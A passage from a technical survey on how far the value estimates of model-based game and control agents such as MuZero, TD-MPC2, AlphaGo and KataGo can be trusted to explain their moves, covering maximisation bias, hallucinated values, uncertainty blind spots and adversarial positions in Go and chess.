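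In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards stayed accurate for a few simulated moves and became blurry by about 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball and the ghosts blurred or disappeared much sooner. Beyond the five steps that MuZero simulates in training, the Atari predictions drifted away from the real game, while the board-game predictions stayed fairly close. The decoded images were also worse for situations from early in training that the finished agent no longer met.

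These pictures are an imperfect guide to what the latent states contain. In Breakout, the decoder failed to draw the ball even from an encoding of the real screen. An agent that scores 359 points must be using some information about the ball, so the decoder evidently missed information that the latent state contains. The pictures may also overstate how much of the game's image an ordinary MuZero's latent states hold, because the decoder's loss pushes latent states to hold one.

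Guei and colleagues also decoded a search tree from Gomoku. Some of its simulations placed a stone on an occupied point. Others continued after the game had ended, and in one line of play White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The decoded boards for these impossible positions were blurry, but White's five in a row didn't change the estimate that Black was winning. Over 500 games, the value estimates stayed accurate for about 10 simulated moves past the end. Such positions made up more of the tree near the end of a game and in longer searches.

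This makes it awkward to explain a move by showing the agent's expected line of play. The agent's estimate was fine in these Gomoku positions, but the line may include illegal moves, and a reader who saw them would reasonably conclude that the estimate was worthless.

### Does averaging correct the errors?

Guei and colleagues attribute MuZero's strength to search values averaging many estimates, so that errors in single estimates partly cancel. To test this, they took the moves of recorded games and compared the value network's average estimate over N successive real positions with its average over the corresponding simulated positions, for N = 1, 15 and 30. In Go and Gomoku, the average tree depth is roughly 15 after 400 simulations and 30 after more than 10,000.

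| Game | What happened to the error as N grew |
|---|---|
| Go | Much smaller with N = 15 or 30 than with N = 1 |
| Gomoku | Similar to Go, levelling off at about 0.2 |
| Pong | No significant change |

In Go, single estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and their average was more stable. In Pong, single estimates were off in the same direction by a fairly constant amount, so averaging them did not cancel the errors.

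This test is easier than actual play is for MuZero. It compares simulated values with the value network's own estimates for real positions, so it misses any error the network makes in both. It also follows only moves that the agent actually made, which leaves out the values of rejected moves, where He and colleagues found the largest errors.

Guei and colleagues add a theoretical argument. Write each estimate for action i as its true value μᵢ plus an error δ. After nᵢ simulations, the search value is

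$$\bar{X}_i = \mu_i + \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i} \delta_{i,t}$$

If the errors cancel, so that the average error goes to zero as the search gets longer, the search settles on the best action. This result is borrowed from UCT, an older selection rule that has no policy prior.

If the errors for an action have an average of bᵢ instead of zero, the search value approaches μᵢ + bᵢ, and the gap between two actions approaches

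$$(\mu_1 - \mu_2) + (b_1 - b_2)$$

A bias shared by all actions does not change their ranking. Suppose two actions have true values of 0.60 and 0.55. If the model overrates both by 0.10, the search finds 0.70 and 0.65, which are wrong but in the right order. If the model underrates the first by 0.04 and overrates the second by 0.04, the search finds 0.56 and 0.59 and ranks the worse action higher, however many simulations it runs.

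The biases probably differ between actions. Every simulation that starts with move A passes through the same predicted state after A, so if the dynamics function gets that state wrong, all the estimates below it can be off in the same direction. The model has also been trained less on some moves than on others. And because search concentrates on actions with high estimated values, it favours actions whose values are overestimated. The next section discusses this upward bias.

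Guei and colleagues' last experiment also gave mixed results. They varied the number of simulations per move and expressed each score as a percentage of the score at 400 simulations. More simulations made the Go and Gomoku agents stronger but made no difference in Pong, where the agent already got nearly the best possible score. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. The researchers suggest accumulated value errors as a possible cause. Another possible factor is that the Atari agents had trained with only 18 simulations per move, so the larger searches took them far outside the conditions of their training.

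Averaging therefore seems to help in Go, where the model is good and the errors vary in sign, but it doesn't justify trusting the comparison between two moves in general.

### Which errors change a decision?

Some errors in a world model don't affect planning. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) set up a gridworld where they could control whether errors affected it. The agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each state. Six matter for the task, including the positions of the agent and the key, and the rest, including a colour signal and the position of a wandering object, don't.

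The experiment compared 55 world models. Forty-eight used the true rules with random noise added to the relevant numbers, the irrelevant ones or both. The other seven were neural networks that learned from recorded play. The planner tried every sequence of moves up to a fixed depth and scored the predicted outcomes with the exact value function, so all the errors came from the world model.

Total prediction error was only weakly correlated with how often the planner reached the goal (rank correlation −0.25), but error on the relevant numbers alone had a correlation of −0.84. Two of the models had nearly equal total errors, 0.151 and 0.152, yet the planner succeeded 97% of the time with the model that had noise only on irrelevant numbers and 37% of the time with the model that had most of its noise on relevant numbers.

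Wang and colleagues acknowledge that part of this result follows from the design. The planner uses only the six relevant numbers, so noise in the others can't affect it. The size of the difference is still informative because researchers commonly judge world models by their total error. But the result depends on the 48 artificial models, and neither measure reliably ranked the seven learned ones.

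A learned model can fail even when its average error is small. Wang and colleagues trained another network on random play, in which the agent seldom picked up the key. At the moment of a pickup, the network predicted 0.19 for "carrying the key", but the door opens only when that value is above 0.5. Every plan that led through the door therefore looked hopeless, and the agent never reached the goal, although the network's average error was small on each of the twelve numbers. Other learned models made errors that persisted along a simulated path. Unlike zero-mean noise, these errors didn't average out across the planner's many paths, so the agent could end up going in circles.

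Which errors matter also depends on the task. In a second version of the game, the colour signal showed which of two goals was safe. A model with noise on that signal succeeded 97% of the time in the original task but only 82% in this version.

Measuring decision-relevant error in MuZero would be useful, but it would first require identifying which parts of a latent state are relevant. When Wang and colleagues estimated relevance from data, their method put about 40% of the weight on irrelevant numbers, even in a small grid. They also tested the squared difference between the exact values of the predicted and real states. Among the 48 artificial models, this measure predicted success as well as the relevance measure did, with a correlation of −0.98 for both. However, it requires exact values, which nobody has for Go or Breakout.

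Researchers can test the model on the event that an explanation mentions. If an agent supposedly went left to fetch the key, they should check what its model predicts at the moment of picking up a key. High average accuracy over thousands of ordinary steps is almost no evidence that the model is accurate at that moment.

### How weak comparisons can improve play

A value estimate can make an agent more successful even if it is a poor guide to which of two actions is better. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both the accuracy of these comparisons and the agent's success. The agent is a small language model that plays ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. It gets 1 point if it finishes the task within 40 steps and 0 otherwise, so the value of a state is the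 probability of success from there.

At each step, the policy proposed four actions. For every different action among them, a learned world model predicted the text that the game would show next, and a critic estimated the probability of success from that point. The agent then took the action with the highest estimate. Gao and colleagues compared this with other ways of choosing, on 274 games:

| How the agent chose its action | Success |
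|---|---|
| One proposal from the policy | 54.4% |
| Majority vote among the four proposals | 56.9% |
| Highest critic value, next text predicted by an untrained world model | 61.7% |
| Highest critic value, next text predicted by the trained world model | 66.4% |
| Highest critic value, real next text | 70.4% |

Values computed from predicted successors brought most of the gain that real ones would have. The world model's predictions were exactly right 99.7% of the time when the next text followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of the time when an action revealed new objects, such as the contents of a closed drawer.

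The comparisons behind these gains look surprisingly bad. At randomly chosen states, Gao and colleagues carried out each proposed action and let the policy play on three times to estimate the chance of success. They found 195 pairs of actions with different estimates, and the critic put only 57% of them in the right order. With so few pairs, that is barely distinguishable from guessing. But the critic did much better when its two values were far apart:

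| Pairs of actions | Share that the critic ordered correctly |
|---|---|
| All 195 | 57% |
| Lower half of value gaps | 53% |
| Top quarter of value gaps | 71% |
| The 12 pairs where one action succeeded in all three continuations and the other in none | 11 of 12 |

The real outcomes used for checking are noisy. Suppose one action leads to success 60% of the time and another 50%. With three continuations each, the better action succeeds more often in only about 63% of comparisons, leaving out ties. Even a perfect critic would therefore agree with the outcomes on only about 63% of such pairs, so 57% probably understates the real critic's accuracy.

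Mistakes also matter little when two actions are nearly equally good. For example, a game might have ten decisions, each between two actions. In nine of them, the actions differ by 1 percentage point in the chance of success, and the critic does no better than a coin flip. In the tenth, they differ by 30 points, and the critic is right 90% of the time. The critic orders only 54% of the pairs correctly, but compared with choosing at random, it raises the chance of success by (0.9 − 0.5) × 30 = 12 percentage points, which is about the size of the gain in ALFWorld.

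Gao and colleagues built a training method, WM-PPO, on these comparisons. It weights each comparison by how often gaps of a similar size matched real outcomes earlier in training. The trained agent acts without the critic or the world model, as Dreamer's actor does. It completed 87.5% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 63.5% for an agent trained with PPO, the standard algorithm WM-PPO builds on.

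The same weighting would improve explanations. The diagnostic agent did choose by the critic's values, so "it took this action because its value was highest" is faithful for every move where the proposals differed. But in half of the 195 pairs, the value gap was no larger than about 0.008, and the critic's order was right in 53% of those pairs. A display that shows 0.508 against 0.500 should include a note that comparisons this close are hardly better than a coin flip. Where the gap is large, the display can show how often the critic's order has been right for gaps of that size, if someone has played out enough of the rejected actions to know.

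## When and why do value estimates mislead?

An agent that plays the action with the highest estimate will, on average, have overestimated that action. Suppose ten Go moves each win exactly half the time, and the agent estimates each move's winning chances with an independent error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 54.6%, because the move with the highest estimate is the one with the most favourable error. Researchers call this maximisation bias.

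### The highest of several noisy estimates

The bias grows with the number of actions. For equally good actions with independent, unbiased, normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by these amounts on average:

| Number of actions | Expected excess |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 4 | 1.03σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 18 (the full set of Atari actions) | 1.82σ |

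Noise also affects the gaps between value estimates. When two actions are equally good, the higher estimate exceeds the lower by about 1.13σ on average, or 3.4 percentage points in the Go example. An explanation that cites this gap gives a reason for the choice, even though the gap is entirely noise.

The bias shrinks when one action is clearly better. If the better of two actions leads by 2σ, the estimate for the action the agent picks is only about 0.21σ too high on average. Errors that all actions share don't cause this bias. Tree search averages away some of the noise, but not errors that recur in every simulation of a move.

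Maximisation biases value estimates more when an agent learns from its own maxima. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, trains an action value towards the reward plus the discounted highest action value in the next state. Suppose taking the maximum adds 0.1 points of bias at every step of a game that never ends, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Each value also takes on the discounted bias of the next one, so the total bias settles at 0.9 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9 points. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) traces work on this problem back to Thrun and Schwartz in 1993.

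Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two sets of value estimates and uses one to choose an action and the other to evaluate it. In the Go example, the first set would give the chosen move about 54.6%, while the second would give it 50% on average, because the second set's errors did not affect the choice.

The 50% figure is more accurate, but the agent used the 54.6% figure to choose its move. A display that replaces 54.6% with 50% therefore explains the choice less faithfully, so it should show both.

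Tran and Yu use a similar safeguard in their hybrid agent. After the planner picks its best sequence, the agent scores it again with four fresh imagined runs and compares the new score with the actor's. This removes the effect of luck in the original runs, but the fresh runs use the same world model and critic, so any errors in them remain.

They also tested the comparisons by taking 500 decisions from each of 18 saved agents on robot tasks and carrying out both the plan's action and the actor's from the same simulator state. A rule that accepted every plan with a positive predicted lead would have executed 91% of the plans, but only about 33% of all plans did better than the actor. When plans were ranked by predicted lead relative to the variation in the actor's returns, 42% of the top tenth did better than the actor, compared with 24% of the bottom tenth. Ties counted as failures, so some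 of the other plans may have tied with the actor rather than done worse.

The size of the predicted lead was still useful for deciding which plans to accept. Tran and Yu let agents continue for 50 steps from 1,800 saved states. In 1,054 of these states, the actor alone would have failed. Planning led to success in 44 of them when the agent accepted only plans with large predicted leads, and in 25 when it accepted every plan. In the other 746 states, the actor alone would have succeeded. Planning led to failure in 13 of them when the agent accepted only plans with large predicted leads, and in 31 when it accepted every plan.

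### Values of situations that can't occur

A learned model can predict a situation that never occurs in the real game. The value function still assigns that situation a value, but no real experience has corrected that value. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) calls these hallucinated values and studies how they spread to the estimates for real situations.

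Dyna agents plan in the background by updating their action values with imagined moves as well as real ones. Borderworld, an example environment for these agents, is a grid with a goal in the centre and a border that the agent can't enter. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. If its model has learned that "west" usually moves the agent one cell to the left, the model may predict the same move beside the border and so place the agent inside it.

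Suppose all values start at 1 and γ is 0.9. An imagined step into the border earns no reward, but the border cell still has its starting value, so the update pushes the value of "west" towards 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In a cell 20 steps from the goal, the best real action is worth 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14, so the agent walks into the wall. It can never reach the border cell, so that cell's value is never corrected.

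To test this, Aminmansour and colleagues planted the fault in an otherwise perfect model and compared five versions of Dyna. Three updated the values of real states towards those of imagined states. The other two used a model that runs backwards, and updated the values of imagined earlier states only towards those of real states. Over 250,000 steps, the first three got stuck with little reward, while the other two kept collecting it. Maps of the learned values showed high values beside the border, which could only have come from imagined moves.

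The planted fault and the high starting values made failure likely, so Aminmansour and colleagues ran further tests with models learned from 100,000 recorded steps and with random starting values. In the simple games Catcher and Puddleworld, the three vulnerable versions did worse than Q-learning, which uses no model, but on Cart Pole two of the three beat it. The versions also differ in how quickly they spread information about rewards, so hallucinated values may not explain the whole difference.

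Continuing to train the model during play didn't solve the problem. If a value estimate is too low, the agent may avoid the experience that would correct the estimate, as with the moves that MuZero underrates.

The Borderworld agent's values are false but still help explain its moves. It prefers "west" because the learned value of "west" is high, and lowering that value would change its preference. The value came from an imagined transition in training, which a list of current values doesn't show.

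Guei and colleagues found that MuZero's search can also evaluate impossible positions. A false value for such a position can affect the current move directly through the search. In Atari, it may also affect the value network's training, because the training targets include search values. It can't affect training this way in board games, where the target is the final result.

### A planner and a value function that assume different play

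TD-MPC2, which plans by scoring short action sequences, can have large value errors even when its world model is accurate. It has two policies, a planner that chooses the agent's actions and a policy network that proposes action sequences and supplies the action that the value function uses to evaluate the final state.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, explain how the two come into conflict. Training pushes the value of an action a in state s towards

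$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

where π is the policy network. But the planner collected the training data, and it may never have taken the action π(s′). The value function then has to guess how good that action is. Training also makes the policy network prefer actions with high estimates, so it tends to find the ones that the value function overrates. The agent doesn't execute these actions, so it doesn't discover the mistake.

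Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a small graph that has two end states, one of them overrated. From one starting point, the planner finds a reward of 10 on the way to the other end state and correctly goes there, so it never visits the overrated state and the error remains. From a different starting point, the same error leads it to the wrong end state. An agent that followed only its value estimates would have visited the overrated state early and corrected the error.

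They measured the error by comparing TD-MPC2's estimates with the average return over 100 episodes in which the policy network acted alone:

| Task | Numbers that make up one action | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Stand | 4 | 15% |
| Dog-Trot | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, sliding task | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

In the last row, the estimate is more than 22 times the real return, so a reader who took it as a forecast would be badly misled.

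These percentages are for the policy network's play, but the agent acts through the planner. So Chang and colleagues compared value estimates with the returns agents got when the planner chose their actions. They also gave TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q, an agent that learns a model but acts without search. The planner made MR.Q overestimate its returns in nearly every environment and usually play worse, even though its model was about as accurate as TD-MPC2's.

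Their remedy is to train ten value functions and use the lowest of the ten estimates, both as a training target and when scoring plans. With a few smaller changes, this produced a new agent, MRS.Q. The scores below are averages over groups of simulated control tasks, on a different scale for the Gym group than for the others:

| Task group | MR.Q, no search | MR.Q with planner | TD-MPC2 | MRS.Q |
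|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

The pessimistic estimate seems to matter when the agent chooses a plan as well as in training. When Chang and colleagues went back to average estimates for scoring plans but kept the minimum for training targets, MRS.Q's score fell by 0.33 on Gym and by 0.19 on HumanoidBench with hands, but hardly changed on the other two groups.

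The new values can be inaccurate even if the agent plays better. The lowest of ten independent, unbiased estimates is 1.54σ too low on average, for the same reason that the highest is too high. The ten value functions learn from the same data, so their errors are probably not independent and the effect should be smaller. Even so, if an agent used an estimate of 80 points because the other nine were higher, "it expected 80 points" is a poor description of the agent.

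TD-MPC2's value estimates can also be too low. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that the planner usually plays better than the policy network, so the value at the end of a plan describes weaker play than the agent will produce. *Dream-MPC* (2026) used TD-MPC2's value networks to evaluate a much stronger agent on the Dog Run task. Networks from a version trained without the planner gave values that were far too low and nearly the same for every episode. Networks from the normal version also gave values that were too low, but by much less. The same value function can therefore be too high for its own policy network and too low for a better player, so whether a displayed value is an overestimate depends on whose play it is supposed to predict.

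### Uncertainty estimates and their blind spots

If an agent could tell which of its values were unreliable, it could discount them. Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, do this in a variant of TD-MPC2. They measure how much several critics disagree about the final state of a plan and subtract a penalty:

$$V_{\text{used}} = V - \eta(u)\,u$$

Here u is the standard deviation of the critics' estimates, and η grows when the disagreement is large compared with recent plans. Suppose two plans have equal predicted rewards and final values of 80 and 82. If u is 1 and η is 0.2 for the first plan, and u is 10 and η is 0.5 for the second, the adjusted values are 79.8 and 77. The agent therefore prefers the first plan, even though its estimated value is lower. Saying that the agent chose the plan with the highest value would be correct only if the explanation specified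 that this was the value after a penalty for disagreement.

On a difficult balancing task, the average score rose from 98 to 387, but results varied widely between training runs. On other tasks the agent did worse than the version it was based on, scoring 658 instead of 852 at running, for example. The researchers also changed two other parts of training, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the penalty. They call disagreement a proxy for uncertainty, not a calibrated estimate of the error.

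In tree search, the uncertainty of a move depends on the whole line below it, so that uncertainty must be carried back up the tree. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) extends the search of AlphaZero and MuZero to do this for epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data rather than from chance in the game. For example, suppose a move's predicted reward has a standard error of 0.1 and the estimated value of the position after it has a standard error of 0.2. If the errors are independent and there is no discount, the sum of the reward and the value has a standard error equal to the square root of 0.01 + 0.04, or about 0.22.

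Oren and colleagues use uncertainty to encourage exploration. Their agent solved variations of Deep Sea, a task with rare rewards, that ordinary AlphaZero and MuZero were practically unable to solve. It also solved them much faster than an otherwise equivalent agent that didn't use search to estimate uncertainty. An exploring agent may favour a move because its value is uncertain, even when another move has a higher estimated value, so an explanation of the move has to include the uncertainty.

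Both uses depend on the uncertainty estimate being high where the errors are large. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found that this is not always true of Dreamer-style world models. They trained such models on four simulated control tasks, five times each, and measured uncertainty by the disagreement among five small added networks that predicted the next latent state. They had the models predict 50 steps ahead, carried out the same actions in the simulator, and compared the predicted body positions with the actual ones.

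The errors in body position grew along the imagined sequences, but the disagreement didn't. It stayed low throughout when the starting states were familiar, and when they were unfamiliar it started high but quickly fell to the same low level.

Berger and colleagues suggest that the model's predictions drift towards situations that were common in its training data. In an invented example, a robot is about to fall, but after a few imagined steps the model predicts that it is running normally again. The five networks agree about the next step because their training data included many running robots. Each predicted step is plausible by itself, so measuring disagreement about single steps doesn't detect that the whole sequence has become false. The evidence is mainly pictures of paths through the latent space, which Berger and colleagues describe as observations, not definitive findings.

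The models also predicted too much reward when they imagined a whole sequence unaided, but their predictions were accurate when they received a real observation before each step. In these tasks, a trained agent often does well in familiar situations, so the predicted return rises when an imagined sequence drifts towards them. A penalty for disagreement wouldn't correct this, because disagreement is low in familiar situations.

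The result is limited because Dreamer trains on imagined sequences of up to 16 steps, much shorter than 50, and the experiments cover neither MuZero nor board games. In models that predict a robot's joint positions directly, disagreement is known to be a better guide to errors along a whole sequence. But an agent's confidence is weak evidence that an imagined line is correct until someone has compared confidence with real errors for that kind of model. The overestimated rewards can affect Dreamer's moves only through training, because its actor picks every action by itself.

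### AlphaGo's lost game

A planner that knows the correct rules can still produce misleading value estimates. Chang and colleagues show this with a chain of states in which one of ten actions leads forward and the other nine lead to a dead end. Their planner has a perfect model and a perfect value function, and tries 1,000 random action sequences. If it looks 3 steps ahead, it has a 63% chance of finding a sequence that stays on the chain. If it looks 10 steps ahead, the chance falls to about 1 in 10 million, so it will almost certainly estimate the value of every plan as zero. AlphaGo and similar programs search far less randomly, but they can also miss a narrow line of play.

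AlphaGo, which searched using the true rules of Go, made its most famous mistake in March 2016, in the fourth game of its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Lee's 78th move, a wedge in the centre, turned the game in his favour. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply at move 79, when its value network put its chance of winning at about 70%, and that this estimate dropped sharply only at move 87.

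AlphaGo's value estimate stayed high for about eight moves after Lee's wedge, half of them AlphaGo's own. DeepMind later said that AlphaGo had put the probability of the wedge at about 1 in 10,000. This helps explain why the search hadn't accounted for it, since the policy prior steers simulations away from such unlikely moves. But it can't explain why the estimate stayed high afterward, because the search was then starting from positions with the wedge already on the board. Either the value network misjudged the new positions, or the search kept missing strong continuations, or both.

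The 70% estimate was wrong, but it was relevant to AlphaGo's play because the value network evaluated the positions in its search. The estimate alone can't explain move 79, though, because it doesn't show how AlphaGo compared that move with its alternatives. Only rerunning the search with corrected values could show whether the false ones caused the mistake.

### KataGo's confidence before losing a group

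KataGo, which also has the true rules, makes a similar mistake, and opponents can cause it on purpose. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Although the program doesn't play Go well, it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is stronger than any human.

Its best-known attack lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small living group. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside, and KataGo fails to defend it in time and loses all of it. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays high until shortly before the capture, when it is too late to save the stones. Strong human players have learned the method and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

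The false estimate probably contributes to these losses. KataGo's search uses the network's predictions to compare moves, so if the network rates the ring as safe, defending it seems to gain nothing. This is a plausible explanation for why KataGo played elsewhere, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues' results don't prove it. The policy network may also give the defending moves very low priors, in which case correcting the values alone might not save the ring.

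A high win rate by itself explains even less. Suppose KataGo estimates a 99% chance of winning whether it defends the ring or plays elsewhere, and it plays elsewhere. The estimates explain why neither move looks urgent, but not why KataGo chose that one. The choice then depends on the prior and on the score term in KataGo's utility, neither of which appears in a display of win rates. The display does include the error that loses the game, which is the 99% estimate for playing elsewhere.

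More search makes the attack less successful but does not stop it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three other defences: training on hand-built positions that show the attack, repeatedly training KataGo against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these protected KataGo against known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defended version, mostly with other forms of the same ring attack.

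These defences change the value estimates, so a defended KataGo may correctly rate the old ring positions as dangerous without having learned when a ring is dangerous in general. The positions used for training are therefore too easy a test of an explanation such as "it defended because the group was weak". A better test would use rings with new shapes and check whether both the estimate and the move change when the group becomes weak.

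### Stones that shouldn't matter

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) misled KataGo without playing a whole game, by adding one or two meaningless stones to Go positions. The stones leave the best move and the likely winner unchanged, so a good player should respond as before. The researchers searched for additions that made KataGo play a move that even a beginner could recognise as bad.

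Adding two stones could make KataGo, running 50 simulations per move, play a losing move in 58% of the games taken from AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo. The positions and stones were chosen to cause mistakes, so this isn't the rate at which KataGo makes such mistakes in normal play.

KataGo had the true rules here too, so it correctly predicted where the stones would be after each move, but its network misjudged the resulting positions. The same network also supplies the policy prior, which has a lot of influence with only 50 simulations, so the added stones may have changed the move through either the value estimate or the prior.

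A search with the new values and the old priors, as suggested earlier for MuZero, would help separate the effects of the values from those of the priors. This should be practical here because the positions differ by only one or two stones and most moves are legal in both. If KataGo then avoids the mistake, explaining the mistake by the values alone would be unfaithful, even if the displayed value had changed a lot.

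### Fortresses in chess

In a chess fortress, one side has a large advantage in pieces but can't break the other side's defensive setup, so the correct result is a draw. Programs often rate fortresses as winning for the side with more pieces, because such an advantage usually leads to a win.

The mathematician Roger Penrose devised a famous chess position that shows how a value estimate can mislead. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops, while White has only a king and some pawns. But pawns lock in the queen and rooks, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White can draw by keeping the king on light squares. A person can see this without calculating many moves, but a program that looks a fixed number of moves ahead finds no forced draw and still counts a huge advantage for Black.

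AlphaZero searches with the true rules of chess, so its search includes no illegal moves through the pawns. But each legal line ends in another locked position, which the value network may also misjudge, so running more simulations doesn't help.

Whether this mistake affects a move depends on when it occurs. Suppose White is already in the fortress and three king moves all hold the draw. If the program rates White's chances after each of them at 5% instead of 50%, the estimates are badly wrong, but whichever move ranks first still draws, and the error doesn't explain why White chose one king move over another. Now suppose White is deciding a few moves earlier whether to enter the fortress, with a true value of 50%, or to keep fighting in a position with a true value of 20%. If the program rates the fortress at 5%, it may reject the drawing plan because of that number, in which case the wrong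 estimate faithfully explains the mistake.

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce such blind spots by training a group of AlphaZero players to play differently. The group solved twice as many challenging puzzles as ordinary AlphaZero, including Penrose positions. Diversity made it more likely that some player would find the solution, but this doesn't show that each player's values became more accurate. An explanation of a move therefore still has to be based on the player whose move was used.

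One can also test a suspected fortress by letting the program play on for the stronger side and watching both the board and the estimate. If the estimate stays at a winning advantage for dozens of moves without any progress on the board, it may be wrong even though it is stable. Neither the estimate nor the program's failure to win can establish that the position is a draw, which requires a proof that the defence holds or an exact solution.
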